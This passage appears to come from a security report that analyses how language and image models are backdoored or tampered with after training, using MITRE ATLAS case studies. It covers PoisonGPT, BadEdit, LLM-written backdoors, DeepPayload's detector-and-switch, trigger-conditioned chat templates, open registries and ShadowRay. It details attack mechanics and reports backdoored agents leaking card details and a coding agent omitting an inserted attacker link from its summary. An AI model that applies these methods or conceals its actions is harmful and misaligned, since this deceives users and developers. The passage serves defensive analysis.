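| 3 | They compare the two models on ToxiGen | Verify Attack | AI Attack Staging |
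| 4 | They upload the edited model under the look-alike name | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Resource Development |
| 5 | Users could download it and build it into applications | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Initial Access |
| 6 | People may lose trust in those applications | Erode AI Model Integrity | Impact |
| 7 | People may lose trust in EleutherAI, or in AI generally | Reputational Harm | Impact |

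The first four steps happened, and the last three are possibilities. Some of the techniques fit only loosely. Verify Attack means checking that an attack works, but the ToxiGen comparison checked whether anyone would notice it. Both Impact steps concern lost trust, which happens only if someone notices the mistake. A student who believes the chatbot and repeats the claim in an exam is harmed more directly, and ATLAS's entries for harm to users and to society could cover this.

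The edit belongs under AI Attack Staging. Huynh and Hardouin changed their own copy of a public model before anyone else had downloaded that copy, so they had no foothold in a victim's system to maintain.

Persistence is a poor fit because the edited model would give the attacker no access to the school's systems. The false fact would survive every restart of the school's server, but Mithril could not log in or give the chatbot new instructions, and might never learn that the school existed. Persistence would fit better if an intruder had edited the model on the school's own server.

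### Is a false fact a backdoor?

PoisonGPT resembles a backdoored model in some ways. It works normally until somebody raises a particular subject, then gives an answer the attacker chose, and ordinary tests miss this behavior. The moon question is a trigger in a loose sense.

The moon question differs from a typical backdoor trigger because it can't be separated from the task. The stop sign classifier reads the same sign correctly once the white square is removed, but nothing can be removed from the moon question that would leave the same question to ask. The model is wrong about this one thing for everyone, every time. That victims ask the question themselves is a weaker objection to calling it a trigger, since the agent backdoor in the previous section also activated when a victim's own request contained a certain file path.

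NIST's category of targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers on a few specific inputs, therefore describes PoisonGPT better than "backdoor" does. Other writers also distinguish the two. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* calls edits of this kind "fact injection attacks", and *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of model editing, discusses backdoors and false facts as separate malicious uses. MITRE's Poison AI Model entry covers both.

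### Editing in a real trigger

Less than a year after PoisonGPT, *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the same general approach to plant a true backdoor. The trigger was the meaningless word "tq", and one task was to make a model label any review containing it as negative.

A trigger is harder to edit in than a fact. ROME can use one key for the moon landing because the subject stays much the same across prompts. The trigger "tq" has to work in any sentence, and its internal representation changes with the words around it. Li and colleagues therefore inserted it into 15 short texts, took a key and a value from each, and spread the edit over three neighboring layers. They made a matching edit from clean versions of the texts to protect the model's ordinary performance. Applying all the edits at once gave weaker results, but applying them in five batches brought the success rate close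 to 100%.

They compared this with fine-tuning on poisoned data, as in BadNets, using the full dataset of 67,349 examples:

| Model | Method | Examples | Time | Attack success rate | Score on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 67,349 | 7,780 seconds | 99.3% | 31.6% (44.5% before) |
| GPT-2 XL | BadEdit | 15 | 120 seconds | 100% | 44.3% (44.5% before) |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 67,349 | 16,190 seconds | 99.5% | 40.2% (55.6% before) |
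| GPT-J | BadEdit | 15 | 380 seconds | 100% | 55.5% (55.6% before) |

The success rates are nearly the same, so the advantage of editing is that it takes few resources and does little damage. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on 15 examples still worked 73.7% of the time, but lowered the score on unrelated questions by about a quarter. Across four tasks, BadEdit succeeded on 96% to 100% of triggered prompts when the prompt contained no worked examples. The tasks were fairly simple, mostly choosing a label, a fact, or a positive or negative tone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes whether BadEdit would work for more complicated output as an open question.

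Later papers have tried to produce more difficult behavior, such as making a safety-trained chatbot comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Earlier edits made the model start by agreeing, but it could still refuse a few words later. *DualEdit* (2025) and *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) both address this weakness. On one benchmark with Llama 2, Yin and colleagues found that an earlier method succeeded on 38.5% of triggered requests, while on another 42.6% the model made a false start, seeming to agree but then giving nothing harmful. Their own edit, which acts on the model's internal tendency to comply instead of on its opening words, succeeded on 60.0% of requests and produced false starts on 13.6%. DualEdit had the same success rate but produced false starts on 29.9%.

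*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes editing a model so that a pattern of internal activity supplied by the hardware, rather than text, triggers the backdoor.

### Asking another model to do it

ROME and BadEdit are specialized algorithms that someone has to understand well enough to adapt. In November 2026, two papers showed that an attacker can instead ask a general-purpose language model to edit the weights. Researchers call this weight-space programming.

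Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of a smaller network and a description of the backdoor they wanted. The editors could not see any examples from the task, run the network or compute gradients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three target networks, with an attack success rate of 100% each time:

| Target network | Weights changed | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
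|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 6 | 94.99% | 94.99% |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96% | 90.53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model that sorts news | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79% | 94.50% |

All five editors succeeded on the digit classifier, and four succeeded on ResNet-18. On the language model, the four editors other than Astra got success rates between 0.9% and 3.5%, against 0.9% for the unedited model. Wang and colleagues evaluated finished edits and did not measure how often a request succeeds, so Astra's 100% does not mean it works every time someone asks. The targets were also small. Even the language model has half a billion parameters, a twelfth as many as GPT-J.

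In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) attacked larger models that read images as well as text, including several that websites could use to screen out harmful pictures. They used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. These agents had more help than Wang's editors, since they could run the target on sample images and receive scores from a hidden test set, but they were instructed not to use training or gradients. Each agent designed its own trigger, a change to the picture too faint for people to see. These triggers made the backdoored screening models rate 93% to 100% of harmful pictures as safe. Each attack cost under $30 in model fees. Mythos's safety filter stopped one run. In the paper's scenario, the attacker uploads the backdoored model to a public repository, perhaps under a look-alike name, as Mithril did.

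This work makes attacks like PoisonGPT more practical. In 2023, the attacker needed a published algorithm and could change one fact at a time. An attacker can now describe a triggered behavior in ordinary language and, at least for small models, get weights that contain it. The attacker still needs write access to the weights, but anyone who downloads an open model has that.

### Does an edit count as training?

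All of this can reasonably be called a training-time attack, because an edit, like training, sets the model's weights before the victim deploys it. NIST's training stage and MITRE's entry for Poison AI Model both cover direct changes to the weights. Zhou and colleagues' survey covers only training-time attacks and includes BadEdit, and another survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, files BadEdit under tampering before a model's release.

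The mathematics of BadEdit also looks like training. Li and colleagues begin from the problem of finding a change Δ to the matrix W that minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

K and V are the keys and values the model already holds, and K_b and V_b are those of the backdoor. Like the combined loss a malicious trainer uses, this objective has one term for ordinary behavior and one for the trigger. BadEdit also uses poisoned examples, but only 15.

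The argument is much weaker for the newest attacks. GPT-6 Astra changed six weights in the digit classifier without examples, gradients or a loss to reduce, which is hardly training in the usual sense. Dabholkar and colleagues call their method "training-free" and contrast it with "training-time" attacks. Yin and colleagues describe weight editing as "post-hoc", or after the fact. If training includes any change to the weights before deployment, the label fits every attack in this section, but readers learn little from it about how the attacker worked.

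It can also lead defenders to look in the wrong place. EleutherAI's data and training run were sound, so an audit of either would have found nothing wrong with GPT-J. Li and colleagues similarly point out that defenses that look for poisoned examples in a public dataset do not apply when the attacker did not use such a dataset. "Post-training weight edit" would describe PoisonGPT more usefully, because it directs attention to the file and its supplier.

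Huynh and Hardouin's remedy is cryptographic proof that a given set of weights came from a given dataset and training program. They argue that rerunning the training cannot provide this proof, because random variation in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get the same weights twice. Their company was about to launch a product that offers such proof. The school could have detected PoisonGPT's change without it, by comparing the file's checksum with that of the original EleutherAI had published.

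Checksums don't help when the attacker presents the edited model as a new one and there is no original to compare it with. The edit may still be detectable from the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of a ROME update to identify the edited layer. Dabholkar and colleagues had a language-model agent inspect weights without running the models, and it flagged every backdoored model in their experiments with no false alarms.

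## Backdoors added without training: a mobile app's model and a chat template

Mithril Security made PoisonGPT by changing a model's weights without further training. In two other ATLAS case studies, the attacker leaves the learned weights unchanged and puts the backdoor elsewhere in the package. One attack adds a much smaller network to an image model inside a phone app. The other adds a few lines to the template that prepares text for a language model.

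### A detector and a switch

BadNets ruled out adding a second network to detect the trigger, because a customer who had chosen the architecture would notice the addition. People who install a phone app have not chosen its model's architecture and have no reason to look at it. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), a different group from the Li and colleagues who wrote BadEdit, exploited this in *DeepPayload*. Their attacker has a copy of the app, including its compiled model, but none of the training data. Compiling converts a model into a compact form for running on a phone and freezes its weights.

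The attacker first converts the compiled file back into a data-flow graph, which is a map of the model's arithmetic operations and the numbers that pass between them. The attacker then adds a second path from the input picture to the output, alongside the original one. On this path, a small network called a trigger detector estimates the probability that the trigger is in the picture. Based on that estimate, a switch outputs either the original model's answer or one that the attacker has fixed in advance.

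In ordinary software, the switch would be an "if" statement. Neural networks consist of arithmetic and have no such statement, so Li and colleagues built one from multiplication and addition. If f(x) is the original model's output for a picture x, and o\* is the attacker's chosen output, the new output is

m · o\* + (1 − m) · f(x)

where m is 1 if the detector's estimate is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cat and 0.1 of showing a dog, and the attacker's fixed answer is 0.99 for dog. With no trigger, m is 0, the first term vanishes and the app receives the original answer. With the trigger in view, m is 1 and the app receives 0.99 for dog, whatever the original model computed.

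This kind of switch is hard to train because training relies on gradual changes in the output, and the switch jumps from one value to the other. The attacker avoids this problem by adding the switch to a model that has finished training.

### The part that had to learn

The detector did need training, which took about an hour. Li and colleagues took five photographs of each trigger object and pasted the trigger into 13,394 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection, at random sizes, angles and brightness levels. They also pasted in unrelated objects so that the detector would not react to just any pasted object. Because the pictures had no connection with any victim's task, an attacker could put the same detector into many different image models.

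To test it, the researchers asked 30 people to take 12 photographs each, some with a trigger object and some without. They tried three triggers:

| Trigger | Triggered photos detected | Detections that were correct | All photos judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

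The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the last figure for the best trigger, and it includes as successes the photographs without a trigger that were correctly ignored. The first column is closest to the usual attack success rate, and it shows 89.3% for the best trigger and only 58.1% for the handwritten letter. Li and colleagues reply that an attacker can choose the object's size, angle and lighting. That is fair, although a trespasser in front of a security camera may get only one try.

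Across five well-known image classifiers, the backdoor added only 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds per picture and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell because the detector sometimes reported a trigger that wasn't there, and the switch then discarded a correct answer. The original model still produces the same answers as before, whereas in BadNets the same weights have to handle both the ordinary task and the trigger, so one can interfere with the other.

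### Fifty-four apps

Li and colleagues collected 43,507 Android apps from the Google Play store and found 116 that contained a model in one of two common formats. They ran an automated version of the attack on all 116, and it worked on 54. The failures had several causes:

| Why the attack failed | Apps |
|---|---|
| The app would not run after somebody repackaged it | 34 |
| The tool could not read the model file | 18 |
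| The model did not take color images as input | 8 |
| The model used an unsupported number format | 2 |

Only the 34 apps in the first row had a real defense, such as checking the developer's signature at startup. The attack failed on the other 28 because the researchers' tool was a prototype. Some of the 34 might still be open to attack by another route, for example if they download their models over the network or keep them in storage that other apps can access.

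"Worked" here means only that the app ran normally with the altered model inside. The paper does not report testing the trigger in all 54 apps, but it describes three examples in detail. A traffic-sign app read a stop sign with a sticker as "no stopping", a face-recognition app accepted the wrong person, and an app that reads banknotes aloud for blind users identified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. Of the 54 apps, 21 had more than 100,000 downloads, and one payment app had over 100 million.

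Li and colleagues also submitted the doctored apps to VirusTotal, and no antivirus product flagged any of them. The researchers expected this, since most antivirus products examine code and the attack changes none. They suggest that developers encrypt their models and check the model file's signature whenever the app runs. They also suggest scanning models for odd structures, which seems promising for this attack because image classifiers rarely have a detector wired around the main network.

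### Persistence before Initial Access

MITRE records the study as a ten-step attack. The researchers search the app store (Reconnaissance) and download the apps (Resource Development), which gives them full access to the models inside (AI Model Access). They then develop the detector and switch (Resource Development). In the fifth step, they insert both into the model, a technique MITRE calls Modify AI Model Architecture and files under Persistence. Next they check that the app still runs and the detector works (AI Attack Staging). The doctored app reaches someone's phone only in the seventh step, through a supply-chain compromise (Initial Access).

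This order is deliberate, because MITRE's data explicitly links each step to the next. There is no victim yet at step five, so the Persistence label can only refer to what happens after installation, when the altered model will load each time the app starts.

Defenders should therefore read the Persistence label as describing the file, not the attacker's location. A security team that associates Persistence with intruders already on its machines might search those machines for signs of tampering and find none, because the tampering happened elsewhere. The team has a better chance of catching this attack when someone installs the app or when the app checks its own model.

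The sequence also puts the case's only training, that of the detector, at step four, before its only manipulation at step five, which changes the victim's model without training it.

### How a template builds a prompt

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The system message holds the operator's standing instructions, and the rest come from the user or the assistant. A language model takes one long string of tokens, so the chat template converts the list into that form. For each message in order, the template writes a marker that shows whose turn it is, copies in the message and marks the end. It then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

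Each family of models learns its own markers during training and performs worse with the wrong ones, so suppliers ship a template with the model. Most templates are small programs in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. These have ordinary uses, such as listing the available tools only when an application has some.

GGUF, the file format from the ATLAS case, stores the chat template as readable text beside the weights. People mostly use GGUF for quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to take up less memory. A model's developer often publishes only the full-size version and volunteers make and upload the smaller ones, so a user who downloads a GGUF file is often trusting a stranger's copy. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* counts more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face as of April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories.

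### A condition that waits for a phrase

The attacker in *Inference-Time Backdoors* downloads such a file, changes the template and uploads the result. Let T be the original template, m the conversation, τ the trigger phrase and π a hidden instruction. The new template T′ works as follows:

- If the user's latest message contains τ, T′(m) is π followed by T(m).
- Otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

The hidden instruction goes at the top of the text as a system message, ahead of anything the operator has written. Models are trained to give system messages priority, so they usually follow the instruction. The user sees only the reply. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds.

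The chat template backdoor does not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because without the trigger phrase the doctored template produces exactly the same text as the original, and the same weights then process it. The phone app's backdoor is less reliable because its detector has to recognize an object in a photograph and sometimes gets it wrong, while the template only has to check whether one piece of text contains another.

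*BadTemplate*, an independent study from the same month, puts the attacker's instruction between the role marker and the message. Its general formula contains no condition, so the instruction apparently goes into every conversation and the model has to detect the trigger. This template is simpler to write, but it no longer guarantees that the model's input matches a clean template's when the trigger is absent, because the instruction is still there.

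### Eighteen models, and some agents

Fogel (2025) described poisoned templates in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, a July post on Pillar Security's blog. *Inference-Time Backdoors*, a larger follow-up study by researchers from Pillar and Fujitsu, tested 18 models from seven families, with between one billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions with the original template and with the doctored one, both with and without the trigger phrase. Comparing these four conditions separates the effect of the backdoor from that of the phrase, which did almost nothing on its own.

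| Hidden instruction | Measure | Original template, no trigger | Doctored template with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give subtly wrong answers | Correct answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Include the attacker's link, visibly | Replies with the link | 0% | 90% |
| Include it in a hidden comment | Replies with the link | 0% | 81% |
| Include it in encoded form | Replies with the link | 0% | 67% |

The trigger for wrong answers was an ordinary request for precision, so the people most likely to use it are those who most need a correct answer. The errors were plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model correctly said a priest without the backdoor, but said a doctor with it. Accuracy with the trigger varied by model family, at 25.3% for the Qwen models and 4.4% for GPT-OSS. The researchers also tested three of the models in four programs that run GGUF files,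 and success rates differed by less than 5% on average.

The researchers suggest that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way, because the attack depends on the model obeying instructions, not on confusing it. They found a correlation but do not claim a cause.

They then put doctored models into AI agents. The first was a shopping agent that used a web browser, and its trigger was wording that normally appears on a payment page. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that never reached a payment page, it sent nothing. The second was a coding agent. When the developer asked it to prepare a finished web application for release, it added a link to the attacker's script and didn't mention the link in its summary of the work. The researchers ran five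 trials with the trigger and five without. These samples are small, but a trigger that depends on an exact text match is more predictable than a learned one.

In both examples, the intended victims supply the trigger themselves, because the attacker chooses a phrase or page that they will produce in their normal work. This choice also determines who the victims are. The file-path trigger in the pretraining experiments exposed the same weakness in the usual account of backdoors, but here the attacker doesn't need poisoned documents.

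Larger tests gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the backdoor achieved the attacker's aim 60.9% of the time with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen's written reasoning often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room before it finished, so its lower figure does not seem to reflect caution. On a second benchmark, the rates were 83.0% for Mistral and 33.5% for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS did what the attacker wanted 17.2% of the time even without a backdoor, so the template accounts for only about half of its 33.5%.

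The abstract's claim that the attack bypassed every defense tested is slightly too strong. One defense, a warning in the prompt, cut Mistral's rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it was impractical because it also stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks. The defenses that left the agent working barely changed the rate.

### Easy to read, rarely read

The researchers uploaded several doctored files to Hugging Face, where the automatic scans did not flag them, and later took them down. The scanners check for malware, unsafe file formats and known vulnerabilities, and a template backdoor has none of these. An older template flaw, from 2024, let attackers run their own code on a victim's computer. Developers fixed it by restricting what templates may do, but the fix does not stop this backdoor, which uses only features that legitimate templates need.

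Yet a template backdoor may be the easiest in the literature to find, because it can be ten lines of readable text rather than a hundred thousand altered weights. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* advises companies to compare a downloaded template with the model provider's own before using it. This comparison catches any addition, including the legitimate changes companies often make. *Inference-Time Backdoors* therefore also proposes looking for a suspicious pattern in which a condition tests the user's words and is followed by a new system instruction. Its researchers admit that a careful attacker could disguise that pattern.

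The 1.8 million files contain only 3,130 distinct templates, so a platform could feasibly keep a list of reviewed templates and send new ones to a human, though the work would be tedious. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. Fogel (2026) has since announced a free scanner and proposed that CycloneDX, a standard format for listing a product's software components, treat the template as a separate item with its own signature.

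There is little sign that criminals use this method. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, which examined GGUF templates at scale, says Pillar's post mattered because it showed how little users can see, not because it demonstrated "a widespread exploit".

### The template in ATLAS

In July 2026, MITRE added the chat template case (AML.CS0064) and its technique, Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003). Besides templates, the technique covers role markers, built-in system instructions, settings for splitting text into tokens, and the format in which a model calls tools.

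The attacker in this case does much the same thing as the one in the app case. Both take a public product, alter it on their own machine and need a victim to install the result. The labels nevertheless differ:

| What happens | Mobile app | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker obtains the original | Resource Development (step 2) | Resource Development (step 1) |
| The attacker develops the backdoor | Resource Development (step 4) | Resource Development (step 2) |
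| The attacker alters the product | Persistence (step 5) | AI Attack Staging (step 3) |
| The attacker publishes it | Not recorded | Resource Development (step 5) |
| The victim takes it in | Initial Access (step 7) | Initial Access (step 6) |
| The trigger appears | AI Attack Staging (step 8) | Execution (step 8) |
| The output goes wrong | Impact (step 10) | Impact (step 9) |

MITRE puts none of the template case's 13 steps under Persistence. This is odd, because MITRE's entry says the technique enables "persistent covert instruction injection", and *Inference-Time Backdoors* lists surviving restarts among the attack's main properties. If Persistence covers what a file will do after installation, as it must in the app case, the doctored template would qualify too.

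The difference may reflect when MITRE wrote each case. The app case dates from February 2022, around when ATLAS described a backdoored model as a persistent artifact on the victim's system. The template case dates from more than four years later and follows the order of events more closely. If timing explains the difference, the newer label better reflects how MITRE now classifies a file that an attacker prepares in advance.

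### What is left of "training-time"

An attacker can also plant a backdoor after the victim has loaded the model into memory, by flipping bits there. *TBT* (2019) describes itself as the first work to do this, and OneFlip (2025) needs to flip only one bit in the entire model. The attack is harder in practice than in theory. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable and that their positions differ between devices, so an attacker may be unable to flip the bit they need.

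If a backdoor is defined as something an attacker introduces during training, neither the phone app nor the template contains one, even though both behave exactly as a backdoored model would.

The attacker trained the app's detector on public pictures, without the developer's involvement. Calling this a training-time attack would fit the app into the definition, but the term would then cover any attack with a learned component and would no longer help developers judge the safety of their own training. The template would still fall outside the definition because it has no learned component.

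They could instead stretch "training" to include everything before deployment, much as NIST does when it places changes to a model's architecture in the training phase. But they would then have to decide whose deployment counts. The payment app was already on millions of phones when Li and colleagues altered their copy, so the attack came after deployment for the app's developer but before deployment for a person who installs the doctored copy. The template researchers prefer the label "inference-time". The template does run at inference, but the attacker planted the backdoor earlier, and the label would also fit the BadNets stop-sign backdoor, which takes effect only at inference. "Distribution" would be a more accurate name for the stage at which the app and template attackers act.

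A better reply is that these attacks tamper with the package around a model, not the model itself. If the user takes the weights out of the doctored GGUF file and pairs them with the original template, the backdoor is gone, because the weights were never compromised. The attack therefore belongs with malware in Pickle files. On this view, a backdoor in the weights still comes from training, or at least from something that sets weights, and the template is a separate problem that looks similar from outside.

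This argument is persuasive for the template but less so for the app. In the app's model, the detector and switch are made of the same operations as the rest of the network and sit in the same graph, and the app receives a single output. Excluding them would mean defining "the model" as only the part that the original developer trained, and nobody running the file would use the term that way.

The choice of definition affects what a company thinks it has checked. A company could verify the training data, the training run and every original weight and still deploy either of these backdoors. A checksum of the whole file would expose both, but a volunteer's quantized copy often has no trusted original to match, because quantizing itself changes the file.

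## Attackers inside model registries and training clusters

The attackers who doctored public copies of the phone app and the chat template still needed someone to install them. An intruder who can write to a company's own model storage can skip that step, because the company's servers already load whatever is there. Security researchers have found thousands of places where an intruder could get this kind of access, and criminals have broken into hundreds of clusters that companies use to train and run models. Reports of an intruder changing a model are much harder to find.

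### Eight thousand open registries

Companies that package software as container images keep the images in a registry, and their servers download them from there. *Silent Sabotage* describes a scan of the public internet that Oliveira and Fiser carried out for Trend Micro. They found 8,817 registries that were supposed to be private but let anyone in without a password. Of these, 6,259 (71%) seemed to accept uploads as well as downloads.

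The researchers sent each registry several kinds of web request and inferred from the responses whether it would accept a new image, but they did not upload any. That method could be wrong about individual registries, but the total is plausible. An independent researcher, whose figures they cite, successfully uploaded harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81%.

Oliveira and Fiser then looked inside 3,579 registries and found 1,453 distinct models. Almost half were in ONNX, a common format for moving models between software frameworks. Some of the models recognized faces, identity documents or objects, and some belonged to companies that sell traffic and crowd surveillance to cities.

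These figures can't be combined to estimate how many models were open to tampering, because the 71% applies to all 8,817 registries, the models come from a smaller group, and the researchers do not report how many of the models were in writable registries. MITRE dates the case study, AML.CS0028, to September 2023, but the models must come from the later scan, because Oliveira and Fiser found no AI images in 2023 and 480 in the year of their later study.

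### Pulling an image and pushing it back

An ONNX file contains a model's weights, a graph of its operations, a description of its inputs and outputs, and general information such as its name. The format has no built-in signature, so anyone who can write to the file can edit any of these parts. An attacker could change the weights or add a layer that reacts to a chosen input, much as the app researchers did. They could also change how the file rescales incoming data, so that an unaltered network receives distorted inputs. Or they could remove the neurons that matter most for one category, such as a certain kind of fraud, so that the model performs poorly only on that category.

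Oliveira and Fiser rehearsed an attack in a mock-up. They started from a registry whose address they already knew, pulled an image to their own machine and extracted the ONNX model. They then edited selected layers or weights, rebuilt the image and pushed it back. They describe the edit only in general terms and give no success rate. The rehearsal therefore shows how an attacker could deliver a doctored model, but the experiments with BadEdit and the phone apps are better evidence that the model would work.

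MITRE records the case in nine steps, and only the first five describe anything that happened to a real registry.

| Step | What happens | Tactic | Did the researchers do it to real registries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the internet for exposed registries | Reconnaissance | Yes |
| 2 | Pull images without logging in | Initial Access | Yes, over 20,000 images |
| 3 | Find the models inside the images | Discovery | Yes |
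| 4 | Gain full access to the models | AI Model Access | Yes |
| 5 | Hold the owners' intellectual property | Impact | Yes, as copies |
| 6 | Change a model's weights | Persistence | No |
| 7 | Change a model's architecture | Persistence | No |
| 8 | Push the altered image over the original | Initial Access | No |
| 9 | The deployed model gives wrong answers | Impact | No |

The exposed registries in Trend Micro's case were real, but the tampering took place in a mock-up and nobody poisoned any training data. MITRE labels the case an exercise, although Trend Micro described it as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack" when announcing that ATLAS had accepted it.

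### Why Initial Access appears twice

The two Initial Access steps concern different systems. In step 2, the attacker gets into the registry, which only stores models. In step 8, the attacker gets an altered model onto the servers that run them.

The second entry depends on how servers request images. A deployment program requests an image by name and tag, for example "traffic-model:latest", and receives whichever image currently has that label. An attacker with write access to the registry can push a new image under the same label, and the next automatic deployment will fetch it. The servers may be well protected from the internet, but that doesn't stop this attack because they accept images from the registry.

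MITRE has a sub-technique for this, the Container Registry branch of AI Supply Chain Compromise, but files it only under Initial Access, so the editors had no other tactic to choose once they had picked it. The label is reasonable if the production servers count as a separate target. But the registry and the servers usually belong to one company, and in an ordinary intrusion, analysts would probably call the move from one to the other lateral movement. ATLAS had no such tactic when MITRE last edited the case, in August 2025. MITRE added Lateral Movement two months later, and its description includes model registries among the systems an attacker may move to. Anyone who counts Initial Access steps as break-ins will count two here, although the company exposed only one entry point.

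The Persistence label on steps 6 and 7 is also a little early. In the mock-up, the attacker edits the model on their own machine, so the edit could equally be labeled AI Attack Staging at that point. Persistence fits after step 8 because, as with ATT&CK's Implant Internal Image, every new server would then start from the altered copy, even if the company had since put a password on the registry.

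Oliveira and Fiser recommend requiring a password even on test registries, logging who accesses them, signing models and storing them separately from the images. The signing key has to be somewhere the registry's users can't reach. A checksum kept beside the image would be little use, because an intruder who can replace the image can replace the checksum too. A company can also have its servers request each image by its cryptographic hash instead of its tag, so that an overwritten image no longer matches the request.

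### A company account that belonged to somebody else

In August 2023, a security researcher known as threlfall_hax registered organization accounts on Hugging Face under the names of real companies (ATLAS case AML.CS0027). Employees found the accounts, assumed they were official, asked to join and uploaded their companies' private models. As the owner of the accounts, the researcher could read and replace every model.

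The researcher then added a Lambda layer, a part of a neural network that runs ordinary Python code, to a model. The code started Sliver, a free program for controlling other computers remotely. The model kept working normally, and the researcher named the Sliver process "training.bin" to make it look like a training job. MITRE says the implant gave the researcher a way into the victim's environment, where they searched settings and notebooks for passwords and keys. MITRE describes most of the later steps only as possibilities. For example, it says the researcher "could have" searched for other models.

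| | Exposed registries | Look-alike account |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the storage | The victim | The attacker |
| How the attacker can write to it | The victim requires no password | The victim's staff upload models to it |
| Tactic for altering the model | Persistence | AI Attack Staging |
| Tactic for putting it back | Initial Access | Resource Development |
| Number of Initial Access steps | Two | One |
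| Did anybody alter a victim's model? | No | Yes, by adding malware |

The look-alike case has one Initial Access step because the researcher owned the account from the start. The first system they had to enter was the one where an employee loaded the model, so AI Attack Staging is a sensible label for the edit.

The two labels happen to match what each victim could have seen. The owner of an open registry could have found an unexpected upload in its own logs, if it kept any. A company whose staff had joined the fake account would have had no logs of activity there, because it did not own the account. It could have detected the attack only by noticing employees sending models to an unapproved place, or a model starting a strange process on one of its machines.

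Neither attacker interferes with training, since both get the models after it has finished. The look-alike attack also leaves the model's predictions unchanged, as do the malicious files that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face. For both reasons, the look-alike attack is not a training-time backdoor, although the researcher had enough access to plant one.

In a related exercise from September 2025, researchers at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, took over the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts, which other people can register, and published malicious models at the old addresses. According to MITRE, they got their code to run on models deployed through the catalogs of two cloud services, Google Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry. They also found reusable names in code, documentation and example notebooks. Like an image tag, the name identifies a place,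 and whoever controls that place chooses the model. The researchers put remote-access malware in the replacements, so this exercise, like the previous one, demonstrated entry rather than altered predictions.

### ShadowRay

ShadowRay was a real criminal campaign that exploited Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI work over a cluster of machines. Users submit jobs through Ray's Jobs API, which requires no authentication, so anyone who can reach the API over the network can run any command on the cluster.

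Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considers this a feature, since Ray is meant to run code. It tells users to keep clusters inside a protected network, but many did not. The flaw is in the public list of vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the entry is marked "disputed", and many security scanners ignore disputed entries.

Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* reports that attackers had been using the flaw since at least September 2023 and that the company found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the victims' graphics processors, and one mining account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its pool. They opened reverse shells to control the machines and copied files of password hashes. They also downloaded a script intended to give them administrator rights.

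Oligo Security also found database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, the payment company Stripe and Hugging Face on the clusters, all of which the attackers could have used. It warned that intruders could steal models, reduce their accuracy or infect them during training.

The sixth of the seven steps in MITRE's ATLAS record, AML.CS0023, is a second Initial Access step, in which the attacker replaces the victim's models with malicious ones. This step depends on the exposed Hugging Face tokens. A token with write permission would let its holder overwrite the models in the owner's account, and anyone who downloaded them afterward would get the attacker's version. Oligo Security confirmed that the tokens allowed this but did not report that anyone had used one to replace a model, so MITRE says only that the tokens "could allow" it.

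ATT&CK's own record of the campaign, MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), does not include the model replacement that ATLAS adds. It lists ten techniques, among them exploiting the Ray servers, stealing password hashes and hijacking computing power, and describes each as something the attackers did. This record is safer evidence of what criminals do, though the ATLAS version is more useful for working out what an exposed cluster could lead to.

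The ATLAS record also has no Persistence step. The statement that the attackers could use the reverse shells to "maintain persistence" is in a step filed under Exfiltration. ATLAS therefore does not list this real foothold on an AI cluster under Persistence, although it lists two registry edits there that nobody made to a real registry.

### The wave of 2025

The flaw was still open in November 2025, when *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a larger campaign by different attackers. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report, though some of the new ones were decoys that security researchers had set up. The campaign may have begun as early as September 2024.

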